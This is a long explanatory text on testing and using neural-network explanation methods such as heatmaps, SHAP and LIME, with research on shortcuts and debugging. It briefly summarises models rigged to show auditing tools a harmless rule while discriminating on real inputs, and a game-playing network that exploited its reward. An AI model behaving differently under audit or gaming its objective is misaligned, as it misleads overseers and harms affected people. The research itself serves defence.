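A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. This takes little compute, but an image full of grey holes is unlike anything the network was trained on, so its accuracy may fall because of the holes themselves rather than the loss of the pixels they cover.

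In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with missing pixels are unlike its training images. They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and more than four-fifths of the original drop came from the mismatch with the training images.

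They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, deleting features in that order still reduced accuracy quickly, so the test made a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the four informative features.

Their own test, *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. They ran it on three image collections with 18 ways of scoring pixels, deleting several different fractions of the pixels and training five networks each time. Gradients, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image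 did far better than random. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance. Averaging the 15 sets of scores without squaring them gave worse results than using a single set.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found much the same on smaller images. With integrated gradients or Guided Backprop, 70% of the pixels could be removed before accuracy dropped. Grad-CAM did much better, but the researchers suspected that this test favors smooth maps. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

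Song, Cha and Seo (2023) support that suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, presented at a workshop in 2026. They deleted half the pixels at random from photographs of birds, and a retrained network was still right on 71% of the test images. When they instead deleted a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was only 28%. Neither deletion depended on what a network had learned. They then blurred the heatmaps from several methods before deleting pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A good score may therefore reflect the shape of the deleted areas more than the faithfulness of the heatmap.

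ROAR can also penalise a map for correctly revealing a shortcut. Suppose a COVID-19 network relies on the side marker in each X-ray, and a heatmap highlights it. If the tester deletes the marker from every image and retrains, the new network can learn from the image's corners or from the lungs instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect. They recommend measuring at several levels of deletion, but that helps only if the map also highlights the substitutes.

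| Method | Randomising the weights | Deleting the top pixels and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | No better than random pixels |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline remains | No better than random pixels |
| Guided Backprop | Map hardly changes | No better than random pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Accuracy falls, though smooth maps have an advantage |

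The plain gradient passes one test and fails the other because randomising the weights shows whether a map depends on the network at all, while retraining shows whether the marked pixels hold information that some network could use. If a person outlined every pedestrian by hand without running the detector, the outlines would probably do well in the retraining test but would fail the randomisation test completely.

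### When two tools disagree

Most developers never run these tests, and many compare explanation methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen those methods disagree. They cared most about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores.

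Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the overlap between two lists of the k most important features:

feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) / k

One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on news articles, photographs and two tables of personal data. One table came from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. For a neural network trained on that table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank for less than a tenth of the top 11 words.

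Disagreement depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a feature. When the features were patches of a photograph, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. When they were single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, was 0.001. Some of the measures can also overstate agreement. COMPAS has only seven features in this data, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 even if both tools are useless.

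In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When they saw a disagreement, they often chose Kernel SHAP. Krishna and colleagues report that in 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements, participants relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to resolve them.

Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a detector's score depends on the brightness x of a pedestrian's coat, from 0 to 1, and is highest in the middle because very dark and overexposed coats are both hard to see:

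score = 4x(1 − x)

For a coat with brightness 0.8, the score is 0.64. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the coat's brightness an attribution of +0.64, since the score would be 0 if the coat were black. The gradient at that point is 4 − 8 × 0.8 = −2.4, so making the coat slightly brighter would lower the score. Both results are correct, and which one a developer needs depends on whether she wants to compare the coat with a black one or predict the effect of a small change in brightness.

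Explanation methods can also agree without being faithful to the network. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, which is unsurprising because both multiply by the input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This might produce networks that are easier to explain, but developers who train for agreement can no longer treat it as independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

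### Explanations that someone has rigged

All of this assumes that the model's maker isn't trying to deceive anyone. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of an input, which often look quite unlike real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models built to exploit this. Each contains a detector that recognises altered copies. The model uses only race or sex to classify real people but applies a harmless rule to altered copies, so the explanation tools report the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues did this with three datasets, including COMPAS, and say that neither tool flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

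Deployers who buy a product they cannot inspect depend most on tools of this kind, so they are the easiest to deceive. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but a supplier who knew of the defence could try to evade it. Access to the weights would protect deployers better, as would testing the product on real inputs that differ in only one respect.

The attack shows that the tools can mislead even when the supplier is honest. They base their explanations on altered copies of inputs, and a model may behave differently on those copies than on real inputs.

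### What the impossibility theorem proves

Developers often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, a high positive score for a sensor doesn't imply that a stronger reading would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the sensor is irrelevant.

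The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as advantages.

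Suppose a developer knows the attribution for one feature of one input and wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases slightly. Her rule for deciding has a *sensitivity*, the chance that it answers "falls" when the output does fall, and a *specificity*, the chance that it answers "rises" when the output does rise. Both refer to the worst case among all the models she might be facing. The theorem states that, for any rule based only on the attribution:

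specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two add up to 1 in both cases, and no rule can guarantee a higher total.

The coat example shows why, since its attribution of 0.64 depends only on the scores at the baseline and at the actual brightness. Any curve that starts at 0 and reaches 0.64 at that brightness would produce the same attribution, whether it is rising, falling or flat there. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size, always contains curves of all three kinds.

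Training might, however, favour functions in that class for which the attributions do work. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on the images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas developers usually look at whole regions, so these results are weaker evidence about smooth heatmaps than about attributions for a table of sensor readings.

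The theorem also leaves a good deal standing:

- For a linear model, these attributions do reveal how the output responds to a feature.
- For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient gives the right answer.
- A developer who knows more about the network than its attributions may be able to do better than guessing.
- The attributions are still correct answers to the question in their own definition, which is how to divide up the difference from a baseline.

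This conclusion matters because people do make the inference it rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain patient entry criteria had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone could not show it.

They propose instead changing the input and running the model. If the network's output cannot change faster than a known limit, they can calculate how many runs it would take to detect a feature that matters. By their formula, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting a single feature that can change the output by 0.01 when it varies by up to 0.05, if the output never changes faster than the feature. Ten features that may act together need roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing this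 way is practical for a side marker on an X-ray, which a tester can swap as a single object, but not for every combination of pixels in a photograph.

A guarantee like this is valuable because it concerns the question the developer asked. Other guarantees are narrower. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that, under stated assumptions, counterfactual explanations can provably meet conditions such as changing few features, but that such a proof doesn't show the explanation is useful in practice. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which are versions of LIME and SHAP, attach an uncertainty range to each score. That range helps a developer see whether a feature's score of 0.45 might have been 0.20 with different random copies, but not whether increasing the feature will raise the output.

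### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her two main reasons are that post hoc explanations are unreliable and that interpretable models are usually just as accurate.

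Rudin points out that an explanation which matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even if their outputs always agreed, the explanation and the model might use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could use race even if COMPAS does not.

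This argument is strongest when the explanation is a second model that imitates the network, such as a decision tree. A gradient or an ablation measures the original network, and the main danger is concluding more than the measurement supports. Rudin herself sees some value in post hoc methods. She describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which showed the type of machine, and says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

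She also has objections that would apply even to a perfect explanation. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A judge who knows something the model doesn't include, such as the seriousness of the present crime, cannot easily work out how far to adjust an opaque score.

Her evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tables of measurements that mean something to a person. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS was no more accurate than this list of rules, which a learning algorithm called CORELS produced:

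- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but it has little bearing on neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 competition to predict who would default on credit, interpretable models did as well as opaque ones that entrants explained afterwards. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data. The team gained more from being able to read the results, because they could then find and correct faults in the data. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model is a similar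 example.

She suggests this is because a limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is plausible when very different algorithms all score about the same, but she presents it as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that the set for a particular problem contains a model simple enough to read.

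Finding that model can also be difficult. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. There are a huge number of possible rule lists, but CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute by ruling out large groups of them at once. Someone also has to know the field well enough to decide what a readable model should look like. Rudin thinks this effort is worth making when mistakes have serious consequences, but many organisations don't employ anyone who can do it.

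She therefore proposes putting the burden of proof on the seller. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), organisations would rarely, if ever, deploy opaque models for such decisions under the stronger rule. That may be right for credit or parole, but for a camera that has to find pedestrians, the weaker rule seems more useful because it would show how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model would lose.

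### Images, sound and language

A person cannot follow rules about single pixels, so Rudin's main example of a readable model for images is the *prototype network*. During training, it selects parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new image, it measures how closely parts of that image resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. The network uses these prototypes and weights to make its decision, so this part of the explanation is faithful by design. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train.

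But an ordinary network still calculates the similarities, so a person can read the final sum without being able to see why two images were scored as similar. Someone who sees two sparrows' heads side by side will assume that the network matched their shape or markings, when it may have matched the blurred green background or the lighting. Developers therefore have to test prototypes by changing the images, just as they would test a heatmap.

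*Concept bottleneck networks* are another compromise. They convert an image into scores for concepts that people have named, then calculate the output from those scores alone. The drowsiness detector in Bhatt and colleagues' study used essentially this design. An engineer can correct a plainly wrong concept score to see what the system would have done.

A concept score does not always measure what its name suggests, as the same company found when its raised-cheek network relied on the mouth. Another problem, *leakage*, can occur when developers train both stages together. Small differences in a score then carry information unrelated to the named concept. For example, closed eyes might score 0.91 by day and 0.93 at night, and the second stage could then use the time of day even though nobody listed it as a concept. Using only yes-or-no scores limits leakage but may reduce accuracy. Leaving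 out a concept that matters may also reduce accuracy, and somebody has to label every concept in the training images.

There is little evidence on audio. Of the 617 recent papers on explainability that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, fewer than 1% showed an application to speech or audio. They also write that no interpretable design is known for large language models and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available. The group, which includes Rudin, still prefers interpretable models where they are feasible, so its disagreement with advocates of post hoc methods is now partly about how often they are feasible.

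### What one heatmap can tell a developer

Suppose a developer runs Grad-CAM on one photograph, and the heatmap is brightest over a pedestrian's legs. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests, so the map probably depends on what the network has learned. She can conclude that the patterns a late layer detected in roughly that area of this photograph counted towards "person".

She cannot conclude that the network recognised legs, or even that the map is specific to people. In an example from Rudin, a photograph of a Siberian husky produced maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that looked essentially the same. A reader who saw only the first map would think that the network had found the dog. The developer can quickly check for this by calculating a second map for something that is not in the picture.

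The dark parts of a Grad-CAM map may matter too, because the method removes evidence against a class and a single layer may not show everything the network used. The map also doesn't show how the detector will respond to the next pedestrian.

The developer can still use the map to design an experiment. She can paint over the legs with the road behind them and see whether the detector still finds the person. She should also paint over patches of the same size elsewhere, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they tested the side markers, and repeat this on a few hundred photographs. If detections fall sharply only when the legs are covered, she has learned that the detector may miss people behind low walls, and she can collect images of them. If detections hardly change, the detector doesn't need the legs to find people in these photographs, however brightly the map marked them.

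A map that highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as the lettering in the corner of an X-ray, is also worth checking. It may be a false alarm, but checking takes an afternoon, and an undetected shortcut could harm patients.

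## Where do the tools fit in everyday development?

Most work on a neural network is collecting data, training, studying mistakes and deciding whether a version is ready for use. Explanation tools help with some of these jobs and add little to others. The table follows one product, a system that detects people beside a truck, from its first requirements to the investigation of an accident. Perhaps few companies follow this whole process, and more than a third of the people using post hoc tools in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had trouble fitting them into their work.

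| Step | Who asks what | What helps most | Record to keep | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety engineer: who will need to know what, and when? | Interviews, then a test for each requirement | The requirement and its test | Build the logging or display it calls for |
| Data checks | Data engineer: what besides people predicts the label? | Counts by source and label, tests on backgrounds alone | Sources, labelling rules, images removed | Relabel, rebalance or collect more images |
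| Training | Developer: is the network learning what we intended? | Accuracy, heatmaps from successive versions | Data version, settings, weights | Continue, or change the data or design |
| Error analysis | Developer: what do these mistakes have in common? | Grouped heatmaps, then edited images | Suspected cause and the test result | Repair and retrain |
| Release review | Reviewer: did the repairs work, and which faults remain? | Results by road and weather, repeated tests on edited images | Signed decision and list of known faults | Release, restrict or reject |
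| Monitoring | Deployer: have conditions changed? | Statistics on inputs and errors, attributions for a sample | Alerts and the inputs behind them | Investigate or restrict use |
| Incident | Investigator: what did the system detect, predict and do? | Time-stamped logs and replay | Timeline and causes | Fix the fault and add the case to the tests |

### Agreeing on what to explain

People who want a system to be explainable may mean different things by "explainable." *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Daimler Truck. (RE is requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system must do and writing it down.) Eight engineers and researchers thought aloud as they wrote explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a real safety feature that monitors the area beside a truck.

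They began in three groups. One used interviews, one brainstormed, and one broke the task into steps to see where an explanation would belong. The groups had no shared idea of what an "explanation" was. The brainstormers moved on to discussing performance and safety, which they found easier, and the third group struggled to connect explanations to particular functions of the system.

New groups then turned the results into structured sentences and diagrams, but were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When they checked the requirements at the end, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. They also had trouble interpreting the legal terms, and no lawyer was present. Habiba and colleagues conclude that vagueness at the first step caused many of the later problems. The findings are preliminary and come from one company. All eight participants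 were engineers or researchers, so the study can't show what truck drivers would have asked for.

Asking users directly is also difficult. They see no downside to having an explanation, so they tend to say yes when offered one. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi et al., 2025) compared two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey with 188 usable responses, all about personnel software at a German IT consulting company. Interviews produced the most distinct needs for the time spent. The survey produced the most needs overall, but many were duplicates. People also came up with more needs, and more varied ones, when they spoke freely before seeing a checklist of possible needs. The paper recommends combining surveys with interviews. That is probably sensible for a truck too, though a driver turning at a junction, unlike someone using personnel software, doesn't have time to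 read an explanation.

The next job is to write each need down in a form that someone can test. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, offer a guideline with ten properties of a good explainability requirement. For example, a requirement should be complete, which means naming the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. It should cover one thing only, and there should be an objective way to check it. Applied to the truck, the guideline might lead to a change like this:

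- **Vague:** The side guard assist shall provide suitable explanations of its mistakes.
- **Testable:** When the side guard assist gives no warning of a person during a track test, the logging software shall store a recording that reproduces the detector's scores for the preceding five seconds.

An engineer checks the second version by replaying 20 recordings, all of which must reproduce their original scores. The first version doesn't specify who needs the explanation or what would make it suitable, so two engineers could disagree about whether the product meets it and have no way to settle the question. The second version covers only one need, so a display for the driver would require its own.

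A requirement can be testable and still specify the wrong thing. For example, five seconds may be too short to show how the mistake began. The developers Obaidi and colleagues surveyed rated correctness among the most important properties, but the guideline omits it because nobody can judge it from the text alone.

Obaidi and colleagues also built a writing tool around the guideline, using a large language model. In a trial with six practitioners, the average time to write a requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen software developers then rated the results, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. One of the weakest requirements written with the tool was that explanations should "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand", without specifying which parts were hard to understand or how to check for improvement.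 All the examples came from reviews of ordinary apps, so the guideline has not yet been tested on a safety-critical product.

### Checking the data and watching the training

Before training, a data engineer can look for shortcuts with no explanation tool at all. The simplest check is to count how often each source, camera or marking occurs with each label. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcuts in many fields, includes hospital identifiers and scanner properties among those that medical networks have used, and a list like that is a good place to start. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.)

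Another check is to remove whatever the network is supposed to recognise. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. When they then gave it skies and bamboo forests with no animals, it labelled 97% of them with the animal paired with that background in training. This ordinary test was enough to prove that the network had learned the backgrounds.

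The truck team could do something similar by erasing people from its images and training a small network to tell which images had contained someone. The engineers would also have to erase patches of the same shapes from images without people, or the network could just detect the holes. If it still does much better than guessing, something in the surroundings predicts whether someone is there. That may be harmless, since people do gather at bus stops, but the detector also has to find a person on an empty road.

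During training, developers mainly watch the error rate. Heatmaps can add information about how the network is reducing it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, followed networks as they learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. For each stage of training, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on each object:

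r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole image) × (area of the image / area of the object)

The method's attribution score is called "relevance". If people take up 2% of a camera image and receive 30% of the relevance, the ratio r is 15. In Breakout, the ball became important to the networks first and the paddle soon after. Later, relevance began to concentrate on the edges of the wall, where a tunnel lets the ball through to the most valuable bricks.

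A developer could track the same number for people in the truck's images. If the number fell while accuracy rose, the network might be learning to use something else. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a case in a pinball game, where a network scored very well but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a valuable switch, which would soon have ended the game on a real machine.

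### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Error analysis usually starts with a model's mistakes, but a shortcut that also works on the test images causes none. Lapuschkin and colleagues found one by examining correct answers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers.

They compared a neural network with a *Fisher vector classifier*, an older type of model that summarises the small patterns in different areas of an image and then adds up weighted evidence. The classifier that became famous for its horses was this older type, not a neural network. Their longer preprint, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), reports each model's average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranks horse images above the rest. The two models looked equally good, with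 80.45% for the older model and 81.60% for the network.

The researchers computed heatmaps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. It starts with the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to neuron j. If two earlier neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2.0, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The process ends at the pixels, whose scores add up to the output. LRP also has versions for other models, including Fisher vector classifiers.

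The network's heatmaps marked the horse and its rider. The older model's heatmaps were often brightest in a bottom corner, where about a fifth of the horse images had a small copyright tag, mostly from the same horse-themed website. Nobody had noticed the pattern in almost a decade, though counting the tags by class would have shown it.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way of grouping them, which they call *spectral relevance analysis*. For the horse images it works as follows:

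1. Compute a heatmap for every image.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 numbers by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Calculate from these links how many separate groups there are, and give the groups to a person to examine.

The calculation in the fourth step uses a table of links, W, and a table D that records how many links each heatmap has. The program computes L = D − W and finds its *eigenvalues*, numbers that describe how the heatmaps are linked. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero. For instance, if heatmap A is linked only to B, and C only to D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several values near zero followed by a jump.

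For the older model, the groups corresponded to four ways of recognising a horse, which relied on the horse and rider, the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. The network's heatmaps for horses formed one main group. When the researchers grouped the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they got sets of similar scenes and colours, and the tag didn't stand out.

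A cluster of bright corners is only a clue, so the researchers confirmed the cause by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, and the model labelled it a horse. The neural network's answer barely changed when they removed the tag. This is the same kind of evidence as DeGrave and colleagues' swapped X-ray markers, and it would be just as convincing if the first clue had come from a guess.

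The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software filled the empty edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They discovered it only after the grouping showed that the network treated aeroplane images in several distinct ways. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that an explanation tool can help people find a shortcut they hadn't suspected, although a person still had to work out what the images in the group had in common.

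### From a cause to a repair

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using such findings to improve the model or the data, but they did not repair the horse classifier. A team that wanted to repair it could crop or paint over the tags in the training images, paste the same tags onto images of cars and cats so that the tags no longer predict anything, or add more varied photographs of horses. The preprint attributes the network's better behaviour partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.

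Another option, for neural networks, is to put the explanation into the training. Adebayo and colleagues mention methods that penalise unwanted attributions. In a simple form, the network would minimise:

ordinary loss + λ × Σ (attribution of each pixel in the tag)²

A larger λ penalizes the network more for giving the tag any weight. Somebody has to mark the tag in every image where it appears, which is easy for a tag but much harder for something like image sharpness. The penalty is on the tag's attribution, which the network may learn to reduce while still using the tag. A clean heatmap after such training is therefore poor evidence that it worked. A better test is to paste the tag onto new images and see whether the answers change.

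Repairing one shortcut may strengthen another. The older model already used hurdles, so it might rely on them more once the tags were gone. The repaired model will probably also score lower. If a fifth of the horse images in the test have tags, and the repaired model misses half of those while the older model recognised them all by their tags, the share of horses found drops by 10 percentage points. A manager who sees only the score will prefer the faulty version. The team needs a test set without tags to compare the two fairly.

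### Does debugging with explanations work?

A success such as finding the horse tag doesn't show how often developers look at explanations and miss the fault. To find out, researchers plant a fault in a network and see whether the explanations reveal it and whether people notice.

Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2020 with four kinds of fault. They examined the heatmaps themselves and also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

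| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | How the testers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Background predicts the label | Bright on the background, as they should be | Doubtful, but some would still have sold it |
| A tenth of the training labels are wrong | Much the same for an example with a right or a wrong label | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |
| Some weights reset to random values | With some methods, hardly any change | Rejected it because of its predictions |
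| Inputs of a kind absent from training | Often looked normal to the eye | Rejected it because of its predictions |

For the background fault, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the type of heatmap, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most testers said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet they rejected this model less firmly than the other faulty models. They may have been unsure how much an odd heatmap matters if the predictions look right. In the other three cases, testers had little need for heatmaps because most people can see when a model has mistaken one familiar breed for another. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might behave differently on a subject they know nothing about.

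The testers could at least see the suspicious backgrounds. A harder test is to find a shortcut that they don't suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding the planted signal to an image of another class changed its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

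The heatmaps marked the hospital tag when it was in the image, but they also marked it for sound networks that ignored it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring visual similarity so that 1 meant identical. For dog photographs, the average score ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks, depending on the method, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A developer who saw the tag marked would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. The heatmaps also did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

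TCAV, which tests for a concept that the user supplies, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks looked alike.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

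| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People were willing to recommend the faulty model when they had no explanation. Explanations made them more cautious and moved their ratings to the middle of the scale, but only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. Those who saw influential training images gave every model the same rating. If everyone in a release review rated a product 3, that would probably not stop its release.

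Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They also object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. Instead, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each planted shortcut, then trained another network to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. They tested it on explanations from networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time. On pictures of simple shapes with a small square as the shortcut, it was right 80% of the time with heatmaps and 89% with influential training images. It often succeeded even when the square was missing from the picture.

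This is an objection to the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it is less useful to a developer than it sounds. The judging network was trained using many networks that had the shortcut it was meant to detect. A developer usually has one network, doesn't know which shortcut it uses, and has no collection of faulty examples for comparison. If she did know the shortcut, she could test for it more quickly by pasting it onto a few images.

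Experience with the tools may not be enough to prevent misuse. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and an interpretable model of the same family as Caruana's, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Since one of the two tools was an interpretable model, faithful explanations alone would not have prevented these problems.

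These experiments mostly used small networks or easy subjects, and none lasted long enough for people to become expert with their own product. Lapuschkin and colleagues did find an unsuspected shortcut, but they were specialists, they compared heatmaps across a whole dataset, and they checked their suspicion by changing the images. Similarly, *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes networks that seemed to have learned how drugs bind to proteins, until control calculations and explanation analysis showed that they were largely remembering similar molecules. To find such shortcuts, developers will probably need to examine explanations for many cases and check each suspicion with a separate test. Finding nothing odd in a handful of heatmaps should not reassure them.

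### Release review and monitoring

At a release review, the most useful product of error analysis is a set of tests. If a truck's worker detector once relied on reflective jackets, the reviewer can have the team edit the jackets out of 200 images of workers and count how many workers the new version misses. If it misses none, the true miss rate for such images is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, provided the images are a fair sample. The reviewer doesn't have to interpret a heatmap, and the team can rerun the test automatically on the next version.

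Adebayo and colleagues' experiments give teams a reason not to ask a reviewer for a decision based on a few heatmaps. If the team includes heatmaps, it should also show some from a version of the network with a known fault. Otherwise the reviewer cannot tell what a bad one looks like. The record should list the faults that remain and the conditions in which they matter, because the deployer may be able to avoid those conditions.

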